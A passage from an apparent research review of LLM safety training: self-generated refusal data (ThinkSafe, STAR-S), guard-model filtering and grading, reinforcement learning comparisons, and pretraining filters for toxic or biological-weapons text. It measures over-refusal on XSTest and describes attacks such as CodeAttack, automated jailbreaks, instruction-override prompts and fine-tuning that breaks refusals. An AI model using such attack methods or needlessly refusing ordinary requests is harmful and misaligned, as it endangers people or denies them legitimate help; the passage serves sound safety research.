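Staying close to the original model should preserve more of its other abilities, but it doesn't make one set of accepted answers safer than another. The guard model's false negatives are also part of $p^{+}$, so the closest distribution that passes the filter may still contain harmful answers.

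If the KL divergence from the training target to the trained model is $\delta$, the guard model rejects at most a fraction $1-e^{-\delta}$ of the trained model's responses. This bound is under 10% for $\delta = 0.1$ but 86% for $\delta = 2$. Like the harm bound for weighted training, it may be very loose for long responses. It also defines success by the same guard model that filtered the data.

### What the refusal instruction changes

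Sampling directly from $p^{+}$ takes many draws for hard prompts. At an acceptance rate of 0.05, a developer needs 20 draws on average to get one accepted answer, and with a single draw per prompt, 95% of such prompts would be missing from the dataset. The refusal instruction raises the acceptance rate during sampling. It doesn't reduce how much the student must change, $-\log a$, because the student must still learn to refuse without the instruction, starting from its original acceptance rate.

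The instruction may also change the proportions of the accepted answers. Suppose it raises the probabilities of the two refusals in the example from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.72 and 0.24. The acceptance rate rises from 0.4 to 0.96, but both refusals become 2.4 times as likely, so they still make up 75% and 25% of the filtered data and the target is unchanged. If the instruction instead gives each refusal a probability of 0.48, the acceptance rate is still 0.96, but half the filtered data is now curt refusals, which adds a divergence of 0.14.

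Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which the instruction multiplies the probability of an accepted response $y$, and let $V$ be the variance of $w$ under $p^{+}$ divided by the square of its mean. In general, the added divergence is at most $\log(1+V)$. An instruction that favours all accepted responses equally has $V = 0$. In the second version of the example, $V$ is one third and the bound is 0.29.

The wording of the instruction also affects the results. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues got similar safety whether they put the instruction before or after the prompt, but instructions to evaluate the risks first, or to examine the user's intent, gave worse results, possibly because they lead less directly to a refusal. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, propose choosing the wording by its flip rate, the share of harmful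 prompts for which it turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. A developer can measure this before training. They trained three models with three instructions each, with flip rates from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to less harmful behaviour after training, with no increase in over-refusal.

### When a teacher costs more

The refusal instruction gives up some closeness on harmful prompts, so the advantage over a teacher is not automatic. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts in the dataset. Let $G_b$ and $G_h$ be the extra divergence that a teacher's answers add on benign and harmful prompts, and $H$ the extra divergence that the refusal instruction adds on harmful ones. ThinkSafe's data is closer to the original model on average when

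$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H) > 0$$

ThinkSafe has no benign term because it samples benign answers without an instruction. About 45% of SafeChain's prompts are harmful, so ThinkSafe would do worse than a teacher only if $H$ exceeded $G_h$ by more than about 1.24 times $G_b$. But a developer could have a teacher answer the harmful prompts and the student answer the benign ones. Then $G_b$ is zero, and the comparison depends only on whether the teacher or the instruction distorts the refusals more.

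Lee and colleagues measure perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's tokens, rather than estimating these three quantities. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's safety data has a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's has 7.35. This supports the argument only loosely, because perplexity also depends on how varied the texts are, and a set of similar refusals is easy to predict. The team also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens and so makes the data more predictable than samples from the model's full distribution.

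### Results on nine models

Lee and colleagues trained nine models with ThinkSafe. The safety average gives equal weight to the harmful response rates on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak and the refusal rate on XSTest. The reasoning score is the mean accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GSM8K) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Safety average (lower is better) | XSTest refusals | Reasoning |
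|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.22% → 29.65% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 44.95% → 43.97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.27% → 17.38% | 1.2% → 2.0% | 64.87% → 64.39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% → 5.05% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.47% → 77.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% → 4.50% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.08% → 78.42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.44% → 3.04% | 1.6% → 2.4% | 82.56% → 82.12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.72% → 5.58% | 1.6% → 4.4% | 82.69% → 82.85% |
| R1-1.5B | 50.24% → 42.20% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.77% → 57.30% |
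| R1-7B | 43.73% → 29.46% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.18% → 69.61% |
| R1-8B | 39.11% → 19.09% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.68% → 67.57% |

Every model became safer, and no model's reasoning score fell by more than one point. For Qwen3-8B, the harmful response rate fell from 35.05% to 9.14% on HarmBench and from 38.35% to 7.35% on WildJailbreak. The gains were smallest for R1-1.5B, which still gave harmful responses to 74% of StrongReject prompts. Lee and colleagues assume that a model already knows how to recognise harm and only needs the instruction to apply that knowledge. R1-1.5B may have improved less because it had less of this knowledge.

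The rise in Qwen3-8B's reasoning score is weaker evidence for self-generated data than it looks. Almost all of the gain comes from GPQA, where accuracy rose by 9 points, while scores on AIME and MATH-500 fell slightly. The other five training methods in the comparison also raised this model's reasoning average, and SafeChain's teacher-written data raised it to 78.68%. The case against teacher-written data is stronger on smaller models. On Qwen3-0.6B, SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 5 points, while ThinkSafe lowered it by 1.

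Over-refusal stayed low but increased for most models. Lee and colleagues write that it was often below the initial model's rate, but their table shows this for only one model. The increases are small. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from refusing one of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to refusing three. The team trained each model once and reports no error bars, so a single difference of this size means little.

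ThinkSafe had the best safety average on eight of the nine models. The exception was R1-8B, which averaged 13.59% with the small dataset from *STAR-1* by Wang, Tu and colleagues and 19.09% with ThinkSafe (lower is safer). On the three harmfulness tests alone, the gap was wider, at 14.1% and 24.9%. STAR-1's drawbacks were an XSTest refusal rate of 12.0% and a reasoning score of 64.51%, 3 points below ThinkSafe's. Teacher-written data can evidently produce a safer model even if the data is further from what the student would have written.

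An experiment with swapped teachers supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-1.5B each write refusals for the other. R1-1.5B's safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen3-1.7B's data, compared with 8 points with its own answers. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, R1-7B improved by 25.3 points, compared with 14.3 with its own answers. But reasoning scores fell in every swap, including by 22.6 points when Qwen3-1.7B trained on R1-1.5B's data. When a student has poor safety, developers may therefore have to choose between a safer model and one that reasons as well as before.

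### Refusals without reasoning traces

To test whether the reasoning traces matter, Lee and colleagues removed them from the refusals but left them in the benign answers. R1-7B's safety average, where lower is safer, rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, slightly worse than with no training. R1-8B's rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its reasoning score fell by more than 3 points. Qwen3-4B's reasoning score fell much further, from 77.2% to 57.8%.

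The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, whose safety average improved from 29.6% to 27.0% without the traces. This contradicts the paper's appendix, which describes the loss of safety as consistent across the Qwen3 models.

These results contrast with the earlier finding that an R1 model was almost perfectly safe on StrongReject when forced to begin with an empty trace. A model trained on the mixed data isn't forced to skip reasoning, so it can either refuse immediately or begin a trace. If a disguised harmful request looks benign, the model begins a trace, and its training data contains no example of a trace that ends in refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's internal state at the start of its trace already strongly indicates whether it will refuse, which makes an early mistake plausible. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and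 not thinking disrupts the model's reasoning habits, but say their experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### The same guard model as filter and grader

In the main experiments, Llama Guard 3 both selects the training data and grades the three harmfulness tests. This could make the results look better than they are in two ways. The model might learn whatever features Llama Guard 3 associates with safety, whether or not its answers are safe. And if Llama Guard 3 tends to miss some kind of harmful answer, that kind stays in the training data and then counts as safe in the tests.

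An independent grader would show how much of the improvement is real. For a rough answer, it would be enough for people to label a few hundred test responses from before and after training, without knowing which are which. If they also found that harmful responses on HarmBench had fallen from about 35% to 9%, the overlap between the filter and the grader would not have distorted the result. A figure above 9% after training would reveal errors that the filter and the grader share.

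The paper's appendices contain no such grader. In the closest runs, WildGuard replaces Llama Guard 3 as the filter, but Llama Guard 3 still grades the harmfulness tests. The results barely changed, with Qwen3-8B's safety average at 5.05% instead of 4.50% and R1-7B's at 28.52% instead of 29.46%. So the improvement doesn't depend on using the same model as filter and grader. But on the larger models the original filter removed so little that replacing it could have made little difference, and any harmful answers that Llama Guard 3 fails to recognise would still count as safe. WildGuard also grades the refusals on XSTest, so the swap creates a new overlap between filter and grader.

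Later papers haven't filled the gap. Fu and colleagues reproduced ThinkSafe while training all of the model's weights, and say that this gave stronger results than the original LoRA runs. They too used Llama Guard to judge harmfulness and WildGuard to judge refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which takes ThinkSafe as its reference recipe, uses the same judges. If these guard models read the reasoning traces as well as the answers, it is also uncertain how well they judge the traces, because *TRACE* describes their ability to detect unsafe content there as largely unexplored.

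The overlap probably doesn't account for most of the improvement. ThinkSafe trains models to refuse, and refusal phrases can mislead guard models, but Llama Guard 3 8B was among the less affected in the main test of this problem. It would have to make far more errors than it did in that test to explain a 26-point fall on HarmBench. The exact rates are less certain, especially very low ones such as the 0.32% on StrongReject.

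To avoid bias in the evaluation, *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) filters with WildGuard but grades harmfulness with another guard model, MD-Judge, and identifies refusals with GPT-4.1-mini. It also trains models on their own answers. On six sets of jailbreak prompts, the average share of safe responses rose from 21.9% to 93.6% for a 14-billion-parameter R1 model. For Qwen3-14B it rose from 20.8% to 95.8% (the paper also prints 94.15%, which doesn't match the six scores). These results support the general approach under a separate grader, but they can't confirm ThinkSafe's own figures.

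### Rejecting needless refusals as well

STAR-S also has a different acceptance rule. Like Beam's judge, it rejects needless refusals, which a filter that checks only safety keeps because they contain nothing harmful.

Such a filter can even increase the proportion of refusals. Suppose a model refuses 5% of benign prompts and answers the rest helpfully, and the guard model accepts every refusal but wrongly rejects 10% of the helpful answers. Out of 1,000 responses, the filter keeps all 50 refusals but only 855 of the 950 helpful answers, so the share of refusals rises from 5% to about 5.5%. The increase is small, but a safety-only filter that accepts all refusals cannot reduce their share.

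ThinkSafe limits needless refusals by leaving the refusal instruction out of benign prompts, not through its filter, so it depends on correct labels. If a harmless prompt were mislabelled as harmful, the model would be told to refuse it, and Llama Guard 3 would accept the refusal. Strong steering can override the content of a request. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher steered towards refusal declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, although the student trained from it did not over-refuse.

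Wu and colleagues keep only refusals for harmful prompts and only non-refusals for benign prompts. The table compares this rule with a filter that checks only whether the response is safe, assuming the guard models make no mistakes.

| Prompt | Response | Safety-only filter | STAR-S rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | keep | keep |
| harmful | harmful answer | drop | drop |
| harmful | safe answer that isn't a refusal | keep | drop |
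| harmless | helpful answer | keep | keep |
| harmless | refusal | keep | drop |
| harmless | answer with harmful content | drop | keep |

As described, the STAR-S rule fixes the needless refusals, but it removes answers that handle a harmful request safely without refusing, such as a supportive reply to someone who asks about self-harm. It also lets through harmful text in answers to benign prompts. Checking the refusal and harm labels together would catch that text.

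The rest of STAR-S is designed to produce good refusals of difficult prompts. It first gives the model five safety rules and five general rules on being helpful and balanced, then starts the model's trace with a fragment of its own earlier, flawed reasoning, which the model has to correct. If the model fails to refuse a harmful prompt, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and must be rejected. This retry can keep prompts that ThinkSafe would lose after one rejected response. STAR-S trains the original model on the accepted responses, leaving the flawed fragment out of the loss, then uses the trained model to write the next round of data. The main results come from the second round.

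Some of the safety learned in training transfers to unfamiliar attacks. CodeAttack hides a harmful request in a Python data structure and asks the model to complete the program. The R1 model gave safe responses to 3.3% of these prompts before training and 88.0% after.

The two-sided rule did not reliably prevent over-refusal. On XSTest and a similar set, OKTest, the R1 model's average refusal rate fell slightly, from 12.9% to 11.6%, but Qwen3-14B's rose from 6.0% to 14.1%. One possible reason is that the filter deletes needless refusals without replacing them with helpful answers. The harmless prompts that the model refuses most often are then the most likely to disappear from the training data, just as hard prompts do under the all-safe rule. The sampling instructions also matter. With the same filter but without the general rules, both models' refusal rates were about 4 points higher.

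Wu and colleagues also trained the two models on answers from three stronger teachers, using the same prompts, rules and filter. STAR-S scored higher on the jailbreak tests than training on any of the teachers' answers. But a plain version of self-training, without the fragments, hints or repeated rounds, scored 81.1% on the R1 model, compared with 87.4% to 92.9% for the teachers' data. On Qwen3-14B it scored 87.4%, about the same as the weakest teacher's data. So STAR-S's higher scores seem to come from the extra steps as much as from training on the model's own answers.

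### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

A developer can also use the guard model's score as a reward. Lee and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The model writes eight responses, and each earns a reward $r_i$ that combines the guard model's probability that the response is safe with a check that the reasoning trace has the right format. The method then calculates

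$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from the original model. The model generates new responses as it changes during training, rather than learning from a fixed dataset.

The team also tested on-policy self-distillation. The model generates a response without the refusal instruction and is trained to match, at each token, the probabilities from a frozen copy that is given the instruction. No guard model filters the responses.

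| Method | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term on benign prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO on guard scores | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| on-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe's time includes 0.45 hours to generate the data. It produced a safer model than GRPO in about a seventh of the time, but the model's reasoning score was nearly 2 points lower. The variant in the third row recovered most of that loss by training the model to match its original token probabilities on benign prompts.

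GRPO trained directly on the kind of score later used to compare the two methods, so the shared grader should, if anything, favour GRPO. It therefore can't explain ThinkSafe's lead.

However, this comparison does not separate the effect of filtering from that of reinforcement learning, because only GRPO lacked the refusal instruction. For a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.05, eight ordinary samples contain no safe response about 66% of the time, so GRPO often has no safe response to reinforce. Self-distillation had the instruction but no filter, and it was about as safe as ThinkSafe. The instruction may therefore account for most of ThinkSafe's safety gain. A run of ThinkSafe without the guard model would test this, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. Their run without the instruction also switched to the all-safe rule, so its result can't be attributed to the instruction alone.

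Fu and colleagues argue that generating responses during training is worth the extra computation. In their measurements on Qwen3-0.6B, the difference between the model with and without a safety instruction is concentrated in the first ten tokens of the response. SFT weights every token equally, so it mostly trains on text that comes after the decision to refuse or comply. Their version of self-distillation also instructs the frozen copy to be helpful on benign prompts. They report a better balance of safety and reasoning than in their reproduction of ThinkSafe, with the largest gains on small models.

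Reinforcement learning can also do much better than it did in the GRPO run. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that training with verifiable rewards raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's rate of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 84% to 100%. The results aren't directly comparable, because that model started out much safer on this test than the Qwen3-4B in ThinkSafe's experiments. Over-refusal could account for part of the gain.

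## Whether models that see no harmful text can still recognise it

The filters described so far remove harmful responses so that a model won't learn to write them. Some researchers argue that this has a drawback, because a model may need to train on harmful text to learn what is harmful. Their claim covers three abilities. Given a forum post that insults disabled people, a model might have to classify the post as hateful, continue the thread without adding more insults, or respond well to a user who asks for help writing such a post. A filter could improve one of these abilities and damage another.

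Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict billions of words of general text. Filters at that stage remove whole documents rather than prompt-response pairs, so the results don't apply directly to fine-tuning.

### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. To test toxicity filters, they scored each document from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, which estimates how likely a text is to be profane, insulting or threatening, and removed every document above a threshold. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the mildest threshold removed 2% of the data and the strictest removed 39%.

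Models trained on more heavily filtered data wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying toxicity. Removing the documents with the lowest toxicity scores instead gave the best identification on every dataset tested.

Having less training data is a poor explanation for why the filtered models got worse at identifying harmful text. The team accepts that it may be why filtering also hurt general question answering, which fell by an average of 2.7% under the strictest filter. In another experiment, they removed one source at a time from the Pile, a collection that includes books, web pages, research papers and code. The last two columns show the change relative to a model trained on the full Pile.

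| Source removed | Share of data removed | Toxicity identification | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb (web pages) | 6.9% | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 26.9% | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2 | +0.6 |

Removing the books hurt identification far more than removing nearly three times as much code. Books and web pages were the sources with the most toxic text, so the content of the removed documents seems to matter more than their number.

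The losses are small, however. On a dataset of offensive social media posts, the model that had never seen Common Crawl scored 89.9 instead of 90.7. The largest drop on any dataset was from 88.7 to 85.3. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing identification, which evidently didn't close the gap completely but left the lower-scoring models fairly good at the task.

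"Toxic" also has a narrow meaning here. Perspective API was trained on comments from online forums, so a politely written guide to making a weapon could get a low score. The experiments therefore concern offensive language and provide little evidence about dangerous instructions.

### Adding toxic text and suppressing it later

Few people use a pretrained model without further training, so toxic output at that stage may not matter if a developer can remove it afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with OLMo-1B, a small open model from Ai2. They pretrained versions of it on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum with unmoderated and often hateful discussion. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points.

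As the share of 4chan text rose, the models became steadily better at classifying text as toxic or non-toxic. Their general knowledge hardly changed. In a check that kept total training tokens equal, accuracy on the broad knowledge test MMLU was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%.

Li and colleagues explain the better detection by how a model stores concepts. A neural network tends to represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

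$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppose the toxicity and medicine directions have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the medicine direction, and the model may get worse at medicine. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect would be much smaller.

The team first studied this in a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional internal state, trained on twelve artificial sequences. Sequences that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and they became less entangled as the team made them more common. If the same holds for toxicity, a model trained on clean web pages would separate it poorly from other concepts.

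Results from the real models fit this account, although the effect is modest. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activations of each of a model's 384 attention heads to separate toxic from harmless text. The average probe was about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none. The difference was clearer among the best heads, the ones that matter for the next step.

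That step was steering, in which the developer shifts the activations of 30 selected heads away from the toxicity direction while the model writes, with a weak, medium or strong push. The team also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, SFT on general instruction data, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives results for the model trained only on C4 and then for the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The first two columns give the toxicity of each model's output on two sets of prompts, from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better throughout.

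| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| prompt | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.27 / 37.62 | 28.00 / 25.78 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
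| DPO | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data started out more toxic than the model trained without it, but ended up less toxic under every treatment. The best share of 4chan data was about ten per cent, and steering worked less well above that.

The steering results overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because steering at the same strength also harmed its language more. It is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering had a loss of 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). Its advantage is more convincing with weak steering and with DPO, where the two models' losses are close and the 4chan model is less toxic on both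 tests.

The advantage almost disappears with SFT, the method this kind of filtering usually serves. After SFT, the 4chan model was only about two points less toxic on each test. This shows that SFT could undo the effect of the toxic pretraining data, but a gain this small gives developers little reason to add such data.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks on 200 harmful prompts. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other. With only 200 prompts, that 7.5-point gap could be chance. The paper therefore offers good evidence about detecting and suppressing offensive language, but much weaker evidence about responding to harmful requests.

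### Reading harmful text without learning to write it

Ordinary training teaches a model to understand and generate text at the same time, by having it predict each next token. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLUNG, a method that separates the two. It leaves harmful sentences in the training documents but stops rewarding the model for predicting them.

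1. A classifier scores each sentence for toxicity, and every token in a toxic sentence gets the label $\ell_i = 1$. All other tokens get $\ell_i = 0$.
2. The model reads the whole document, including the toxic sentences.
3. On the harmless tokens, it trains in the usual way. On the toxic ones, a different term $f$ replaces the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \Big[ (1-\ell_i)\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \ell_i\, f(x_i) \Big]$$

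In the masked version, $f$ is zero, so the model is not trained to generate the toxic tokens. In the unlikelihood version, $f(x_i) = \log(1 - p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$, which penalises the model for assigning them probability. A toxic token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01.

The model can still learn from the masked sentences because they help to predict what comes next. For example, suppose one user in a thread insults another, and a third replies, "That was a cruel thing to say about her illness." The reply is harmless, so the model trains on it. The model can predict "cruel" and "illness" much better if it has encoded the meaning of the insult. Training therefore adjusts how the model represents the insult without ever rewarding it for producing one.

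Wang and colleagues tested this on a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, whose developers had already filtered toxic text from its pretraining data. They continued training on about 4 billion tokens, including 212 million from Reddit documents that had failed the original toxicity filter. The classifier rated 34 million of these Reddit tokens as definitely toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 97 million as not toxic. The masked version excluded the definitely and possibly toxic tokens from the loss. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse.

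The team measured detection by training probes on the models' internal activations to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and measured generation by scoring the models' continuations of 2,000 prompts with Perspective API. Models trained with either version of the method detected toxicity better than a model trained on the Reddit documents in the ordinary way, and wrote much less of it. A model evidently does not need to be trained to write toxic text in order to recognise it.

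The 4chan experiment had no comparison with harmless forum text. Wang and colleagues provided one by training a model on only the non-toxic sentences from the same Reddit documents. Its detection did not improve, so familiarity with how people write on forums can't explain the gain.

The separation was imperfect. The original OLMo model, which saw none of the Reddit text, still wrote the least toxic output. Adding more toxic data made the masked models' output somewhat more toxic, though far less so than with ordinary training. The unlikelihood version also made the model worse at predicting even harmless Reddit text.

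The better balance between detection and generation remained after SFT on 150,000 general instruction examples. SFT also improved detection in all the models, including those that had seen no toxic Reddit text. So a model pretrained on filtered data can recover some detection ability later, without a dedicated set of toxic documents.

### Removing text to remove knowledge

In these experiments, losing the ability to recognise harm is an unwanted side effect of filtering. Filtering can also be used deliberately to keep a model ignorant of certain material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons from pretraining data so that people who download an open model could not easily restore the missing knowledge.

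They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list first flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. The stricter filter deleted every flagged document, which removed between 8% and 9% of all documents. A milder filter sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those that were merely about biology. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so less training can't explain the results.

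The tests used harmless questions on topics such as virology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The team first removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. This was sensible, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than guessing. They scored about the same as the model trained on unfiltered data on general knowledge and common sense.

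The filtered models also resisted learning the missing knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers over 10,000 steps. According to the paper, this is more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to make it fail quickly, but had no effect on the filtered models.

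The team also wrote false versions of the biology papers and added them to the training data, hoping to teach the models incorrect facts. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the questions.

### Why offensive language is different

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, which fits the results well. A laboratory method consists of particular facts that appear in few documents, and a model that hasn't read those documents can't easily work the facts out. Writing an insult takes only common words and some idea of what hurts people. A model trained without the worst examples can therefore still be offensive, but it has fewer examples to help it recognise offence.

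Their tests of models from an earlier project, which filtered out harmful web text in general, support the distinction. Those models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones.

A model that knows nothing about a subject may find it harder to recognise a dangerous passage about it. This matters when the passage is part of the prompt, as it might be for a chatbot with web search, because the biology models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models know, and the models had no instruction tuning, so the results don't show whether ignorance makes refusals less reliable. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood retraining together with a supplied passage.

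### Responding well to a harmful request

Recognising harmful text is useful to a chatbot only if it changes the response. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, come closest to testing how pretraining filters affect this. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. They then fine-tuned every model for safety, and after that on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The table gives the final models' attack success rates.

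| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| all the web text | 38.8% |
| only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| with moderately harmful text rewritten to explain its context | 33.6% |
| with refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| with educational texts on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

The last three rows are cumulative. The model that saw only the safest text did worst, and Maini and colleagues conclude that it never learned how to respond to harm.

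A rise of five points is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. The safest subset also has less varied text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of removing harmful text. The table also reports results from after the models were trained on mathematics. Right after safety fine-tuning, a model pretrained on the unfiltered text complied with few harmful requests, but the mathematics training nearly quadrupled its attack success rate. The table therefore compares how well safety training survives later fine-tuning, and doesn't show that a model with clean pretraining data is unable to learn refusals.

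The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much larger, and it came from adding material that explains harm or shows how to refuse. Adding safety examples also had a large effect on safety scores in Tülu 3. A developer who worries about what a filter has removed may therefore do better to write such examples than to put the harmful ones back.

Maini and colleagues also inserted a special marker into harmful passages to teach the model to distinguish them from other text. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when they used the marker during pretraining, compared with about 30% when they used it only in fine-tuning. Part of that difference probably comes from the rewritten texts and refusals that the pretraining version also appears to have included. Even so, the result suggests that methods tested in pretraining may be weaker in a short fine-tuning run.

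Fine-tuning can also change a model's responses while leaving its recognition of harmful requests intact. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examines three code-writing models before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. After fine-tuning, the models complied with most harmful requests, yet probes on their later layers still separated 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 benign ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.97. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random benign one.) The two sets of requests may differ in easily detected ways, such as vocabulary, and a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Still, the fine-tuning plainly left the difference between the two kinds of request in place and broke the link between that difference and refusing.

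### Training on mistakes with an explanation

If a model can recognise harm but doesn't act on it, showing it more harmful text may be less useful than showing it what is wrong with that text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, tried the second approach in post-training. They started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with no safety training. When they asked it to analyse its own answers to harmful requests, GPT-4 rated the analyses higher than the answers. The model could often explain what was wrong with an answer it should not have given.

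Their method turns these explanations into training data.

1. The team asks the model for a harmful answer, using words such as "unethical" in the prompt to encourage one.
2. The model then explains why the answer is harmful. The prompt tells it that something is wrong.
3. For training, the request and the harmful answer go into the prompt, without the hint, and the explanation becomes the response.
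4. The model trains on these examples together with ordinary helpful answers and safe answers to the harmful requests.
5. In use, a reminder in the prompt asks the model to be harmless.

If a user asks how to plant drugs on someone and Alpaca suggests a way to do it, a safety filter would delete the exchange. Chen and colleagues keep it, but put Alpaca's suggestion in the prompt so that the model isn't trained to generate it. They train the model to respond that framing a person is a crime and could send them to prison.

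They had 10,260 harmful requests for training and tested the models on 1,523 others.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness on ordinary requests (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| none (Alpaca) | 52.5% | 6.21 |
| SFT on safe answers | 63.0% | 6.27 |
| reinforcement learning from human feedback | 64.1% | 6.30 |
| safe answers and explanations written without the hint | 63.3% | 6.30 |
| safe answers and explanations written with the hint | 72.4% | 6.38 |
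| the same, with explanations by GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | 6.31 |

The model in the fourth row also read the harmful answers during training, but the explanations were poorer because nobody had told Alpaca to look for a fault. It did no better than the model trained only on safe answers. The gain of about nine points therefore depended on a good explanation of the error, not just on seeing harmful text. This result also makes it unlikely that the extra examples or the reminder in the final step explain the gain.

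The benefit was smaller for a model that already had safety training. ChatGLM-6B gave harmless answers to 95.3% of a broad set of harmful prompts before the extra training and 96.1% after it. The rate rose more on prompts that tell the model to ignore an earlier instruction and write something harmful instead, from 68.4% to 85.3%, while SFT on safe answers reached 77.2%. That test had only 136 prompts, so the method's lead over SFT is about eleven answers.

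UnsafeChain's corrected answers can't serve as a second test of this idea, because the student never sees the unsafe response that GPT-4.1 replaced.

### How far this applies to a fine-tuning filter

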